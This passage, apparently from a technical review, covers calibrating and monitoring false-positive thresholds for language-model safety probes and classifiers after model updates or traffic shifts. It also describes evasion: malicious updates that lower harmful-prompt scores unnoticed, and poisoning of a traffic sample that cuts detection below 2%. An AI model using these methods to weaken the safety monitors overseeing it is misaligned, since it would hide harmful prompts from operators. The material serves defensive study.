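These calculations assume independent items, so the operator has to decide what one item is. Gao's AgentDojo cases each consist of up to ten attempts at the same task, and a case counts as a false alarm if any benign attempt scores above T. If attempts are independent and each has a 5% FPR, a case with ten benign attempts has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1% chance of a false alarm, and a case with twenty has a 64.2% chance. An operator whose reviewers handle whole conversations should therefore treat each conversation as one item when setting and checking T.

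Treating related items as independent also makes the sample look larger than it is. A common approximation for the effective sample size is n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the group size and ρ is the correlation between flags in the same group. If the 1,000 benign prompts came from 100 users who wrote ten each, and the correlation was 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 182 independent prompts. The interval around a measured FPR of 1% would then widen from 0.5%–1.8% to about 0.3%–3.8%. In an extreme case, all ten flags behind that 1% could come from one user with an unusual writing style.

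### Estimating the rate from the mean and spread

A direct count at a 1% target depends on very few prompts, because only about ten in 1,000 lie above T. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check uses all of the scores instead:

1. Take the stored benign prompts that set T, and compute the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of their scores on the old model.
2. Score the same prompts on the updated model with the same probe, and compute the new mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁.
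3. Treat both sets of scores as normal. The estimated share above T is 1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀) before the update and 1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁) after it.
4. Divide the second share by the first. Shire and Kim average this ratio over five probes.
5. Raise an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

In the earlier example, where an update shifted and stretched normally distributed benign scores, the estimate rises from 1% to 6.4% and the check raises an alarm. Suppose instead that the mean falls from 0 to −0.3 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1, with the threshold T still at 2.326. The two changes nearly cancel at T, so the estimate is 0.85% and the check raises no alarm.

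Real scores are not exactly normal, so either estimate may be wrong on its own. Dividing one by the other cancels much of the error if the upper tail has a similar shape before and after the update.

### How well do the checks work?

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 layer cells, each a combination of a Phase 1 update, a data set and a model layer. They called a cell damaged if the FPR on separate benign prompts had at least doubled or fallen to half or less. About 103 cells were damaged and 53 were not, though the exact counts depended on how they divided the prompts.

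| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Direct count above T, stored prompts | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Estimated rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.966 | 0.543 |
| AUROC rule | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The direct count and the estimated rate performed about equally well. Shire and Kim give no intervals for these figures, and the 156 cells come from only nine pairings of an update with a data set, so the small differences between the two checks mean little. Results also varied by update. In the Qwen2.5-7B update, an average of about three layers were damaged, and the estimated-rate check flagged only one of them.

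The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the old and new scores of the same benign prompts and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. It missed the fewest damaged cells, but also raised an alarm in nearly half of the undamaged ones. A gap anywhere in the distribution can trigger an alarm, while the FPR depends only on the share of benign scores above T. In the example where the FPR barely moved, from 1% to 0.85%, the largest gap is about 0.12, close to the middle of the distribution. With 1,000 scores in each sample, a gap of 0.061 is enough for an alarm at the usual 5% level. More data makes such unnecessary alarms more likely, because the test then detects even smaller changes.

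The AUROC rule comes from Duan's criteria and flags a cell if the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. It flagged two cells, both damaged, but missed about 100 other damaged cells because most of these updates moved the benign scores without changing the ranking much. Comparing the two models' internal states isn't a reliable check either. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure was at least 0.993 out of a maximum of 1 at every layer, yet the FPR more than tripled.

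Damage occurred in more than half of the 156 cells, which makes a check that raises many alarms look better than it would if damage were rarer. If only one update in ten caused damage, about half of the estimated-rate check's alarms would be correct, compared with about a fifth for the KS test.

A KS test on live traffic is also hard to interpret because the traffic includes harmful prompts. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with an earlier benign reference. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor detected the change and raised no alarm in a matching run where nothing changed. But most of the new prompts were harmful, so the monitor was largely detecting a rise in attacks, which need not affect the FPR. For one classifier, the monitor also raised false alarms 5.4 times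 as often on varied real-world traffic, unless Leong recalibrated it on similar traffic.

#### Damage that benign prompts cannot reveal

Checks that use only benign prompts cannot detect a loss of TPR caused by lower scores on harmful prompts. Shire and Kim tested this by training malicious updates that each lowered the scores of one category of harmful prompt. For one of the three categories, TPR fell by at least ten percentage points in three of five training runs without either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check raising an alarm.

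A small secret set of labelled harmful prompts, 47 to 99 per category, did reveal the loss in those runs. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it. The check covers only the categories in the set.

### Checking repeatedly

A 5% chance of a false alarm may be acceptable for one check, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every repeat. With independent daily checks, it reaches 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, after 30 days. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a false alarm is almost certain within a year. A Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance at 5% or less by dividing the 5% by the number of planned checks, but it makes each check less sensitive and requires the operator to set the number of checks in advance.

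Alarm limits that ignore the sample size can be even worse. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift. One of the detectors tested was the population stability index, which compares two histograms and conventionally raises an alarm above 0.2. It raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 items a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200 items a day. An operator who scored 100 benign items a day and raised an alarm whenever the measured FPR was at least twice a 1% target would also get false alarms, because two or more flags would occur by chance on about 26% of days.

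#### Anytime-valid monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore harmless changes and allow continuous checking without extra false alarms. Their method tracks an error rate the operator chooses, such as the FPR. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the current rate exceeds an upper bound on the source rate plus a tolerance. The lower bound is anytime-valid, meaning it holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level such as 5%. The method needs labels, so tracking the FPR requires a continuing supply of items that someone has confirmed as benign.

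An operator can build such a monitor as a series of bets against the claim that the FPR is within its limit. Suppose the target rate is 1% and the limit is 2%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2.5 whenever a benign item scores above T, and by 0.969 whenever one doesn't. At an FPR of exactly 2%, the expected multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969, which is just under 1, and at a lower FPR it is smaller still. The stake therefore doesn't tend to grow while the FPR is within its limit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

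With these multipliers, the monitor would raise an alarm after roughly 200 benign items if the FPR rose to 5%, and after roughly 30 if it rose to 15%. At an FPR of 3%, the stake would usually shrink, so the monitor might never raise an alarm. With smaller bets, the monitor would eventually detect the rise to 3%, but it would take longer to detect a large rise.

The limit must also allow for sampling error in the original threshold. If 10 of 1,000 calibration items scored above T, the true source FPR could plausibly be as high as 1.7%, so a monitor with a limit of exactly 1% might eventually raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a similar failure in a monitor that counted a safety classifier's low-confidence items and was set to allow false alarms in 30% of runs. The monitor raised a false alarm in all 90 runs without drift, because low-confidence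 items made up 6.1% of the calibration data and 7.3% of the later traffic. The runs all used versions of one stream, so they are far from 90 independent tests.

Farran compared an anytime-valid monitor with seven standard drift detectors on simulated data. Over 2,500 observations without drift, his monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of 10,000 runs, within its 5% guarantee. Four of the seven standard detectors, at their default settings, raised one in more than 90% of runs. But another, ADWIN, had a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and detected drift sooner than Farran's monitor, so a method without a long-run guarantee can still do better over a limited period. Farran's monitor tracks probability calibration in a regression model, not an FPR, and requires observed outcomes.

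#### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some systems move T automatically, raising it after each flag and lowering it slightly after each unflagged item, so that the share of items flagged stays near α. In these systems, that share is weak evidence of whether anything has changed. According to *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026), a sudden rise of δ in every score produces only about δ/η extra flags in total, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.05 and a rise of 1, the system produces about 20 extra flags and then returns to its usual rate. If the same rise happens gradually over 100,000 items, the share flagged increases by only 0.02 percentage points during that period.

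## How is the threshold set again with benign examples from the target?

If the old threshold no longer gives the intended false-positive rate, an operator can often keep the detector and compute a new T. The rule is much the same as before and still needs no harmful examples, but the benign scores must now come from target conditions.

### Which benign items does the operator need?

The operator can re-set the threshold T with the same benign items used to check it. If only the model has changed, these are the stored prompts, scored by the new model. If only the traffic has changed, the stored prompts would give the old T again, so the operator needs new benign items from the target. If both have changed, the operator needs new benign items from the target, scored by the new model.

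According to Shire and Kim, *The base case* re-set a probe's threshold at later stages of a model's training by matching the old threshold's decisions on benign inputs. This restored the false-positive rate only when the inputs came from the population used to validate the threshold.

The threshold should also be set on benign examples that weren't used to build or repair the detector. If an engineer refits a probe on the stored prompts, labelled as benign, the probe will tend to score those prompts lower than new benign ones, so a threshold computed from them will be too low. The engineer can avoid this by splitting the stored prompts into one set for the repair and another for the threshold.

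Public prompts carry a similar risk, because the new model may have seen them in training. Before fine-tuning on two safety data sets, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples from one and 2,243 from the other because their prompts also appeared in the data for the probes. An operator can't remove examples from another company's training data, so private prompts are safer, although it's unclear how much difference this makes in practice. The operator should also control who can change the calibration set, because outsiders who can add to it can corrupt it.

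### The procedure

1. Fix every part of the detector, including any refitted probe or realignment map, and decide what counts as one item.
2. Collect n benign items from the target that played no part in building or repairing the detector.
3. Score them with the detector as it now runs, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a position k in the sorted list. For an FPR that averages no more than α, k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A larger k gives a stricter threshold and a stronger guarantee.
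5. If k is greater than n, the set is too small for this target rate, and the operator has to collect more items or accept a higher rate.
6. Set T to the k-th lowest score, and flag only scores above T.
7. Count the flags on a separate set of benign items, and measure the TPR on any labelled positive items.

For 1,000 benign items and a false-positive rate of 1%, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 990.99, which rounds up to k = 991, so the threshold T is the tenth-highest score.

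In step 6, an item whose score equals T passes, so ties can make the detector more lenient than intended but can't raise the FPR. Shire and Kim's rule flags scores equal to T. If no score is high enough to keep the number of flagged calibration items within the limit, they set T to infinity, so the detector flags nothing.

Neither rule can produce an FPR that no threshold gives. Suppose 40 of 1,000 benign items share the highest possible score. A threshold can flag all 40, for an FPR of about 4%, or none, and both rules flag none. The operator could flag a random quarter of the tied items to get 1%, but few would want to treat items with identical scores differently. A score with finer gradations is usually a better remedy.

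### How far can the realised rate be from the target?

A re-set threshold depends on which benign items happened to be in the calibration set. If the items are independent and no scores tie, the distribution of the resulting error is known exactly and doesn't depend on the detector or the shape of its scores.

For each calibration item, consider the share of all benign traffic that scores above it. For a randomly drawn benign item, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The n calibration items therefore mark n random points on the line from 0 to 1 and divide it into n + 1 gaps, which have an average length of 1/(n + 1). The realised FPR is the share above the k-th lowest score, which is the (n + 1 − k)-th point from zero. Its average is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), and its full distribution is

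realised FPR ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

Gao used this beta distribution to test for a shift. With n = 1,000 and k = 991, the realised FPR averages 10/1,001, or 1.0%, and lies between 0.5% and 1.7% 95% of the time.

The gaps are also why step 4 uses n + 1. In the ten-item table at the start, the quantile rule put T at 5.5, the second-highest of five benign scores, for a target rate of 20%. A threshold set this way would flag an average of 2/6, or 33%, of new benign items from the same population. Step 4 gives k = 5 and T = 7.6, which would flag 17% on average. With 1,000 items, the correction only lowers the average from 1.1% to 1.0%.

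#### An average, or a limit that usually holds

An average of 1% means that many re-sets end up above 1%. The realised FPR is at most α when at least n + 1 − k calibration items come from the top-scoring share α of benign traffic. The number of such items is binomial, so

P(realised FPR ≤ α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≥ n + 1 − k).

At k = 991 this probability is 54%, so 46% of calibration sets would give an FPR above 1%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying at or below 1% needs k = 996, since the probability is 93% at k = 995 and 97% at k = 996. The realised FPR then averages 0.5%, half of what the operator was willing to accept. In the earlier Gaussian example, reducing the FPR from 1% to 0.5% lowers the TPR from 75% to 66%.

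Larger calibration sets reduce this cost, as the next table shows for a target rate of 1%.

| Benign items | k for an average of 1% | 95% range of realised FPR | k for 95% confidence of at most 1% | Average realised FPR at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 297 | 0.2% to 2.4% | 299 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 991 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 996 | 0.50% |
| 5,000 | 4,951 | 0.7% to 1.3% | 4,962 | 0.78% |
| 10,000 | 9,901 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 9,917 | 0.84% |

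Split conformal prediction, a general method for setting error rates with held-out data, gives an average guarantee. Over repeated draws of a calibration set and one new benign item, the chance of a false alarm is at most α. Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and then tries to minimize the other, can give a high-probability guarantee. Shire and Kim credit Tong and colleagues with a method that bounds the FPR with high probability from independent benign examples. They note that their own reset threshold doesn't have this guarantee, but that a threshold could have it if it were set using benign prompts from the deployment's own population, scored by the updated model.

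The high-probability guarantee needs a minimum number of benign items. Even the strictest usable threshold, the highest benign score, keeps the false-positive rate within the limit α only if at least one calibration item scores in the top share α of benign traffic. With n items, the chance that none does is (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be 5% or less. The smallest n is 299 for a limit of 1%, 59 for 5% and 29 for 10%. The average guarantee needs only 99, 19 and 9 items for the same limits. At either minimum, the score of one unusual benign item sets the threshold.

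#### The guarantees in use

In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) tested the high-probability rule on detectors that look for defects in images of manufactured parts. Deng set each threshold on 150 defect-free images to give 95% confidence that the FPR would be at most 10%. The rule gives k = 142, for which the beta distribution predicts an average FPR of 6.0%. On other defect-free images, the nine combinations of detector and imaging method had average FPRs close to this prediction, from 4.8% to 6.8%.

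On a second collection of images, which showed magnetic tiles, two detectors had average FPRs of 7.3% and 7.5%. In one of three random divisions of the images, one detector's FPR was 12.3%, above the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, under which about 3% of calibration sets should exceed the limit at k = 142. Deng also proves that the guarantee still holds when scores are tied, if the detector flags only scores above T. With 150 images, the lowest FPR limit that an operator could guarantee with 95% confidence is 1.98%, so Deng's calibration sets were too small for a 1% limit.

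The TPR can vary far more than the FPR between calibration sets. The AUROC of one of Deng's detectors varied by about 0.006 across three splits of the images, but the share of point defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. There were only 33 of these defects, and each split also changed the normal images that the detector used as a reference, so the threshold may not explain the whole range.

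*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee on local hospital data. The software outlines organs in CT scans, and the error to be limited is the share of an organ's volume that the software misses. With thresholds set on one collection of scans, this error exceeded a 10% limit for seven of 12 organs on another collection. For the six easiest organs, setting useful new thresholds took 10 to 15 local scans with the average guarantee and 25 with the more efficient of two high-probability methods.

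With 25 scans, the average guarantee held, but for the worst organ 17.4% of patients had a miss rate above 10%. With the high-probability method, the worst figure was 1.0%. The sample sizes don't carry over to the FPR, because these are miss rates and each patient contributes a proportion instead of a single flag. But the choice is similar, in that a hospital can satisfy the weaker guarantee with fewer labelled scans if it accepts a less strict threshold.

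Deng points out that neither guarantee covers a further shift. Both also require independent items. Each high-probability guarantee applies to only one re-set, so if an operator re-sets the threshold at every release with 95% confidence each time, the false-positive rate may exceed the target after as many as one release in 20.

### Re-set thresholds after real model updates

In their nine Phase 1 cells, Shire and Kim reset the 1% threshold on 1,000 benign prompts scored by the updated model. The FPR then averaged 0.98 to 1.02 times its target with stored prompts and 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh prompts. The cells include the Mistral-7B update on Aegis, which had raised the FPR the most. Resetting the threshold also worked for the small neural-network probes they tested in the same cells.

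Each of those figures is an average over many divisions of the prompts. They show that re-setting the threshold has little systematic error, but an operator re-sets it only once per update. Under the beta distribution, a single re-set with 1,000 prompts will usually give a false-positive rate between 0.5 and 1.7 times the intended rate.

The new threshold also removes any increase in TPR that came from flagging more inputs overall. For the Mistral probes on Aegis, the update doubled the TPR from 39.6% to 79.1% at the old threshold, but at the new threshold it was only 35.1%. On WildGuardMix, the TPR was 71.3% before the update and 62.6% at the new threshold. So the update made detection at a 1% FPR somewhat worse for these probes, although it barely changed their AUROC. In the other seven cells, the TPR at the new threshold was close to its value before the update, or higher.

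A similar-looking repair, which Shire and Kim call restandardization, keeps the old T and recomputes, on the new model, the means and standard deviations that the probe uses to standardize activations. When they used the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, the FPR was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they used only benign prompts, the FPR overshot its target, and the result was worse than no repair in eight of the nine cells.

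This probably happens because the probe's zero point was the average of a mixture that was half harmful. Recomputing the mean on benign prompts alone moves the typical benign prompt up to the zero point, closer to the threshold. An operator with only benign examples should use them to choose T and leave the standardization unchanged.

### Calibrating the whole curve at each release

Resetting a threshold corrects only one operating point, but some services use several. A service might block an item at one score, alert a reviewer at a lower score and log the item at an even lower one. Other teams may also have written those scores into their own software. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, proposes recalibrating the detector across the whole range of FPRs at each release, so that users never have to change their thresholds.

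The method sorts the benign scores of the new release and estimates the FPR at each one. For the k-th highest of n scores, Berlin estimates the FPR as (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365), which approximates the median of the beta distribution, rather than as the mean, k/(n + 1). A curve through these points converts any raw score to an FPR, and a fixed scale then converts the FPR to the score that users see. On this scale, an FPR of 10% corresponds to 0.10, 1% to 0.30, 0.1% to 0.50 and 0.01% to 0.70, with intermediate values spaced by the logarithm of the FPR. For example, a raw score that 0.3% of benign items reach becomes about 0.40, whichever release produced it.

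Unlike Platt scaling, Berlin's conversion uses only benign items and converts each score to a measure of how rare it is among them. The published score therefore keeps its meaning if prevalence changes. It does not measure how good the detector is, since a useless detector would get the same scale.

Berlin tested the method on a public dataset of 284,807 credit-card transactions, using a logistic regression fraud detector. He calibrated on 59,706 legitimate transactions and measured the FPR on 139,315 others.

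| Published score | Raw score | Target rate | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0008 | 10% | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 0.0036 | 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.0207 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.9993 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

A round-number threshold such as 0.5 can be misleading because FPR targets of 10%, 1% and 0.1% all correspond to raw scores below 0.03, while a target of 0.01% requires a score close to 1. Berlin chose logistic regression because the probabilities from boosted trees, another common type of classifier, saturated at an FPR of about 0.1% on these data and couldn't support stricter thresholds.

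The last row rests on only 13 false alarms, and its 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. By Berlin's approximate rule, estimating an FPR p to within a relative error r takes n ≈ 4/(r²p) benign items. For r = 0.25, that is 6,400 items at a target FPR of 1%, 64,000 at 0.1% and 640,000 at 0.01%. The method extends its curve in a straight line beyond the highest benign scores, which completes the scale but adds no evidence about the true rate.

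This experiment used one detector and one randomly split data set, so it shows that the calibration is accurate when nothing shifts. It doesn't test the claim in the paper's title, that the scale stays stable when a new model replaces the old one. The calibration should hold after an update because it is redone on the new model's scores, but only if the benign items represent current traffic.

Berlin assumes that attacks change quickly while benign traffic stays comparatively stable. That may often be true, but a change in legitimate mail raised the FPR of the phishing classifiers described earlier.

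### Ranking each score within its own pool

One scale for all traffic can still treat parts of it unequally, because benign scores may be higher in one language or for one group of customers. An operator who knows which pool an item belongs to can rank its score among benign items from that pool only. For an item with score s, the operator computes

p = (1 + number of the pool's benign items that score s or more) / (n + 1),

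where n is the number of benign calibration items in that pool, and flags the item if p is at most α. Statisticians call this number a conformal p-value. With 1,000 benign items and a target of 1%, the rule flags an item if no more than nine of them reach its score. That is the same as setting T to the tenth-highest benign score in each pool, so each pool gets the average guarantee separately.

In the earlier Gaussian example, where every score rose by 1 in half of the traffic, a single new threshold restored the overall FPR but not the FPR in each half. The TPR was 82% in the shifted half and 47% in the other, for an average of about 64%. Separate thresholds of 3.326 for the shifted half and 2.326 for the other give both halves an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%. Ranking within pools can improve detection as well as fairness because it removes a difference between pools that is unrelated to harm.

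Each pool needs its own calibration set. To be 95% confident that a particular pool's false-positive rate stays at or below 1%, the operator needs at least 299 benign items from that pool. If there are 12 pools and the operator wants 95% confidence that all of them meet this limit, they can divide the permitted 5% chance of failure by 12, which raises the minimum to 546 items per pool. Adhikary and colleagues made the same correction for their 12 organs, which roughly doubled the number of local scans they needed.

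### What can a correct false-positive rate leave unrepaired?

Resetting the threshold with benign examples from the target sets the FPR to about α, and the target's ROC curve then determines the TPR at that FPR. If the same increasing function has changed every score, the ROC curve is unchanged, so resetting the threshold also restores the original TPR. Otherwise, the TPR may be much lower than before, even with the FPR at about α.

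In the Gaussian example where only the benign scores rise by 1, the AUROC falls to 0.921. Setting the threshold again raises T from 2.326 to 3.326, which brings the FPR back from 9.2% to 1% but cuts the TPR from 75% to 37%. Checking the FPR again wouldn't reveal that about half of the detections have been lost. An operator who can afford more reviewers might prefer a threshold between 2.326 and 3.326.

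In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models that take images and text, to detect requests that are unsafe given what the image shows. They trained the probes on one safety benchmark and tested them on another, in both directions, using four layers from each of two models. At thresholds set for a 5% FPR on the training benchmark, the FPR on the other was as high as 79.5%.

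Re-setting T on the second benchmark's benign items brought the FPR to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 cases. Close agreement with the intended rate was inevitable because the researchers measured the FPR on the same items that set the threshold. In a separate experiment, they set a 5% threshold on some of each benchmark's images and tested it on others from the same benchmark, and the FPR ranged from 2.2% to 6.7%. With 264 to 343 benign calibration items, sampling error alone would produce a similar range.

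After the threshold was reset, the transferred probes caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of unsafe requests, averaged over layers. Scores with no information would catch 5%. Zhang and colleagues also used the test labels to choose the best possible threshold, but this raised the range only to 6.9% to 14.8%. The transferred probes' AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.67, so no threshold could have made them effective. Probes trained on the second benchmark itself caught 34.4% to 88.9%. The transferred probes needed new training data, but an operator who checked only the corrected FPR would have missed this.

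A detector can have a low TPR after its threshold is reset even if neither the update nor the new traffic damaged its ranking. Tehabsim and colleagues found low TPRs even for detectors with a high AUROC. They recommend reporting the TPR for each attack family at stated target FPRs, along with the realised FPR and a description of the benign prompts used to set the threshold.

An average FPR can also hide a group with a much higher rate. If 5% of benign users have an FPR of 15% and the other 95% have one of 0.26%, the overall rate is about 1%, which meets a 1% target, but the small group receives three quarters of the false alarms. The CT study found a similar problem with miss rates. A single threshold for all organs, set and tested on the same kind of scan, exceeded the permitted miss rate for five or six of the 12 organs because it was too lenient for easy organs and too strict for hard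 ones. Separate thresholds help only if the operator knows the groups and the detector can identify which group an item belongs to.

### Rules that need examples of both classes

Some operators choose a threshold to balance false positives and false negatives instead of meeting a false-positive target. A common choice in medicine is the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, the TPR minus the FPR. Finding this threshold requires labelled positives from the target as well as benign examples, and it doesn't hold the FPR at any particular value.

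In the Gaussian example, Youden's index is highest at a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the two averages, where the FPR is 6.7% and the TPR is 93%. If the benign scores rise by 1, the index is highest at 2.0, where the FPR is 15.9% and the TPR is 84%. The FPR more than doubles even though each threshold maximizes the index for its own distributions.

Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, used this index for networks that detect glaucoma in retinal photographs. They trained five types of network on each of three public collections and tested them on the other two. They then chose new thresholds using a random 10% of the target images (48 to 70 labelled photographs) and tested those thresholds on the rest.

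| Threshold and images | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Source threshold on source images | 13.0% | 83.1% |
| Source threshold on target images | 49.4% | 72.6% |
| New threshold on target images | 33.0% | 60.9% |

With the new thresholds, the detector raised a third fewer false alarms but missed more disease. The average of TPR and specificity rose only from 0.616 to 0.639, and with three repetitions of the experiment, that gain could be due to chance. Larger samples hardly helped, as even using 30% of the target images raised the average only to 0.645. Most of the loss in performance came from worse ranking, with AUROC falling from 0.913 to 0.702. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well resetting the threshold works when the ranking is intact.

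The index can also leave the original threshold poorly determined. In 13 of the 15 networks trained on one collection, the scores separated the validation images perfectly, so many thresholds were equally good. Across all 45 networks, the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.08 to 0.95. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that some false alarms on new images may come from this arbitrary choice. A rule based on benign scores would have picked a definite threshold. The study's target samples each had roughly 30 to 50 healthy images, just enough to be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 10%.

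Another drawback of maximizing accuracy is that the best threshold depends on prevalence. In the Gaussian example, it is 1.5 if half the items are positive and 3.8 if one in 1,000 is. At 3.8, the FPR is below 0.01%, but the detector catches only 21% of positive items. An operator who maximizes accuracy on a sample that is half harmful and half benign will therefore set a threshold that is much too low for traffic where harmful items are rare.

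In *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026), prevalence also makes a repair look more effective than it is. The paper's probe reads a video model's activations and estimates whether the video so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. On a new collection, the probe kept an AUROC of 0.748, but the old threshold labelled 99.3% of clips "ready" and was right only 13.8% of the time. Choosing a new threshold with eight videos from that collection raised accuracy to 86.5%, close to the best possible threshold's 86.8%. But these figures imply that only about 14% of clips were ready, so labelling every clip "not ready" would also be about 86% accurate.

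However, most of those clips were not ready, and Ben-Ami and colleagues report that even the best threshold beats always giving the same answer by at most 2.8 percentage points. Eight videos were enough to correct the old threshold, which was clearly wrong, but a detector that never flagged anything would have achieved nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

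## Can the threshold be corrected from unlabelled traffic alone?

An operator who can't collect benign items from the target usually still has plenty of unlabelled traffic, because the detector scores everything that passes through it. That traffic mixes benign and positive items in unknown proportions, so the share of items scoring above T doesn't determine the FPR. Suppose 500 of 10,000 items score above T. If the traffic contains 9,500 benign items, of which 95 score above T, and 500 positive items, of which 405 do, the FPR is 1%, as intended. If all 10,000 items are benign, the FPR is 5%.

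More traffic doesn't settle the question, because the whole histogram of scores can be identical in the two cases. The share of traffic that the detector flags, f, is

f = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR,

where π is the prevalence. Traffic reveals f but none of the other three quantities, so a change in f alone can't show whether the FPR has moved, as Shire and Kim also note.

Knowing the prevalence alone is not enough. Even if the operator knows that exactly 500 of the 10,000 items are positive, the 500 flags could all be correct (an FPR of 0%) or all be false alarms (an FPR of 5.3%). Tasche (2025) makes the equivalent point about probabilities in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, where many different conversions give an average that matches a known prevalence. Shire and Kim cite a proof in *Rankings survive, scales drift* that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can give calibrated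 probabilities after every update.

One of Tasche's proposals is to assume that the AUROC has stayed the same and that the ROC curve has a standard shape,

TPR = Φ(c + Φ⁻¹(FPR)), with c = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

Normal scores with equal spreads produce this curve, which Tasche uses to estimate probabilities of default on loans. The curve also makes the equation for f solvable. With an AUROC of 0.983, as in the Gaussian example, and 5% of traffic flagged, the FPR is 1.2% if the prevalence is 5%, 3.3% if it is 2%, and 5% if it is zero. If the AUROC has dropped to 0.921, the FPR at 5% prevalence is 2.5% instead of 1.2%. So an intact ranking can help an operator locate the threshold, but only if the operator also knows the prevalence and the shape of the curve.

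### Keeping the flagged share constant

Quantile transfer assumes that the prevalence is stable, and sets the new threshold so that the detector flags the same share of traffic as before:

1. Score a sample of traffic with the old model, and record the share above T.
2. Score a sample of traffic with the new model.
3. Set the new T so that the same share of the second sample lies above it.

Shire and Kim tested this on their nine Phase 1 cells, using 1,000 prompts of which 1% were harmful. With the same prevalence before and after the update, the FPR was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. Some error is expected even with a stable prevalence, because the flagged share also depends on the TPR. If an update makes the detector catch fewer harmful prompts, the method flags more benign ones instead. The Mistral-7B update on WildGuardMix lowered the TPR at a 1% FPR by about nine percentage points, which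 by the equation above would raise the FPR to about 1.08 times its target.

The method did much worse when harmful prompts rose from 1% of traffic to 5%. The FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the TPR fell to 21%–23% in the Aegis cells and about 32% in the two WildGuardMix cells. When 25% of traffic was harmful, the TPR was 4%–5% on Aegis and 6%–7% on WildGuardMix. The filter therefore misses the largest share of harmful prompts when they are most common, and arithmetic explains most of this. In the Aegis cells, the detector had flagged about 1.4% of traffic before the update. If it still flags 1.4% when 25% of prompts are harmful, it can catch at most 5.6% of them, even if every flag is correct.

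A fall in the prevalence of harmful prompts does less damage. If there were none, the FPR would equal the flagged share, which was 1.4% to 1.7% in these cells.

After a model update, the operator can avoid the problem by scoring one stored sample of traffic with both models. The prevalence is then the same in both steps, even though it is unknown. This is a good option for an operator who has kept old traffic but never labelled it. It doesn't help when the inputs have changed, because the two samples must then come from different periods.

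Any user can influence the sample by sending prompts. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who fills part of it with the harmful prompts that score highest after the update. When these made up 1% of the sample, the detector still caught 15% to 49% of harmful prompts, but at 2% it caught less than 2%. A threshold set on known benign prompts is even more sensitive, because ten of these harmful prompts among 1,000 reduced the share caught to between 0.6% and 1.7%. But to insert them, an attacker would need access to the operator's stored prompts.

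### Restandardizing on traffic

Restandardization recomputes a probe's averages and spreads but keeps T. It assumes that the reference prompts have the same mix of benign and harmful items as the probe's training data, which is rarely true of live traffic. Shire and Kim found that with 1% harmful traffic, the FPR was 4.7 to 9.8 times its target in the Aegis cells and 22 and 24 times its target in the two WildGuardMix cells. On the training prompts, it was at most 1.71 times its target.

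The Gaussian example gives an error of about the same size. The average score is 1.5 in a sample that is half harmful and 0.03 in traffic that is 1% harmful. Restandardizing on the traffic raises its average to match the balanced sample's, so every score rises by 1.47. With T still at 2.326, the FPR becomes about 20%. This calculation ignores the change in spread, but it shows that the method can go badly wrong even when the model hasn't changed.

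Restandardization is harder to poison than quantile transfer, since a few extreme prompts hardly move an average. In the same simulation, the attacker had to supply 10% of the traffic sample on Aegis, and 25% on WildGuardMix, to lower the TPR by ten percentage points. This robustness helps little, because the result is already far off without poisoning.

### Weighting stored benign items to match the traffic

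If the inputs have changed, an operator can give more weight to those stored benign items that resemble the new traffic. This is importance weighting, which Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) built into conformal prediction:

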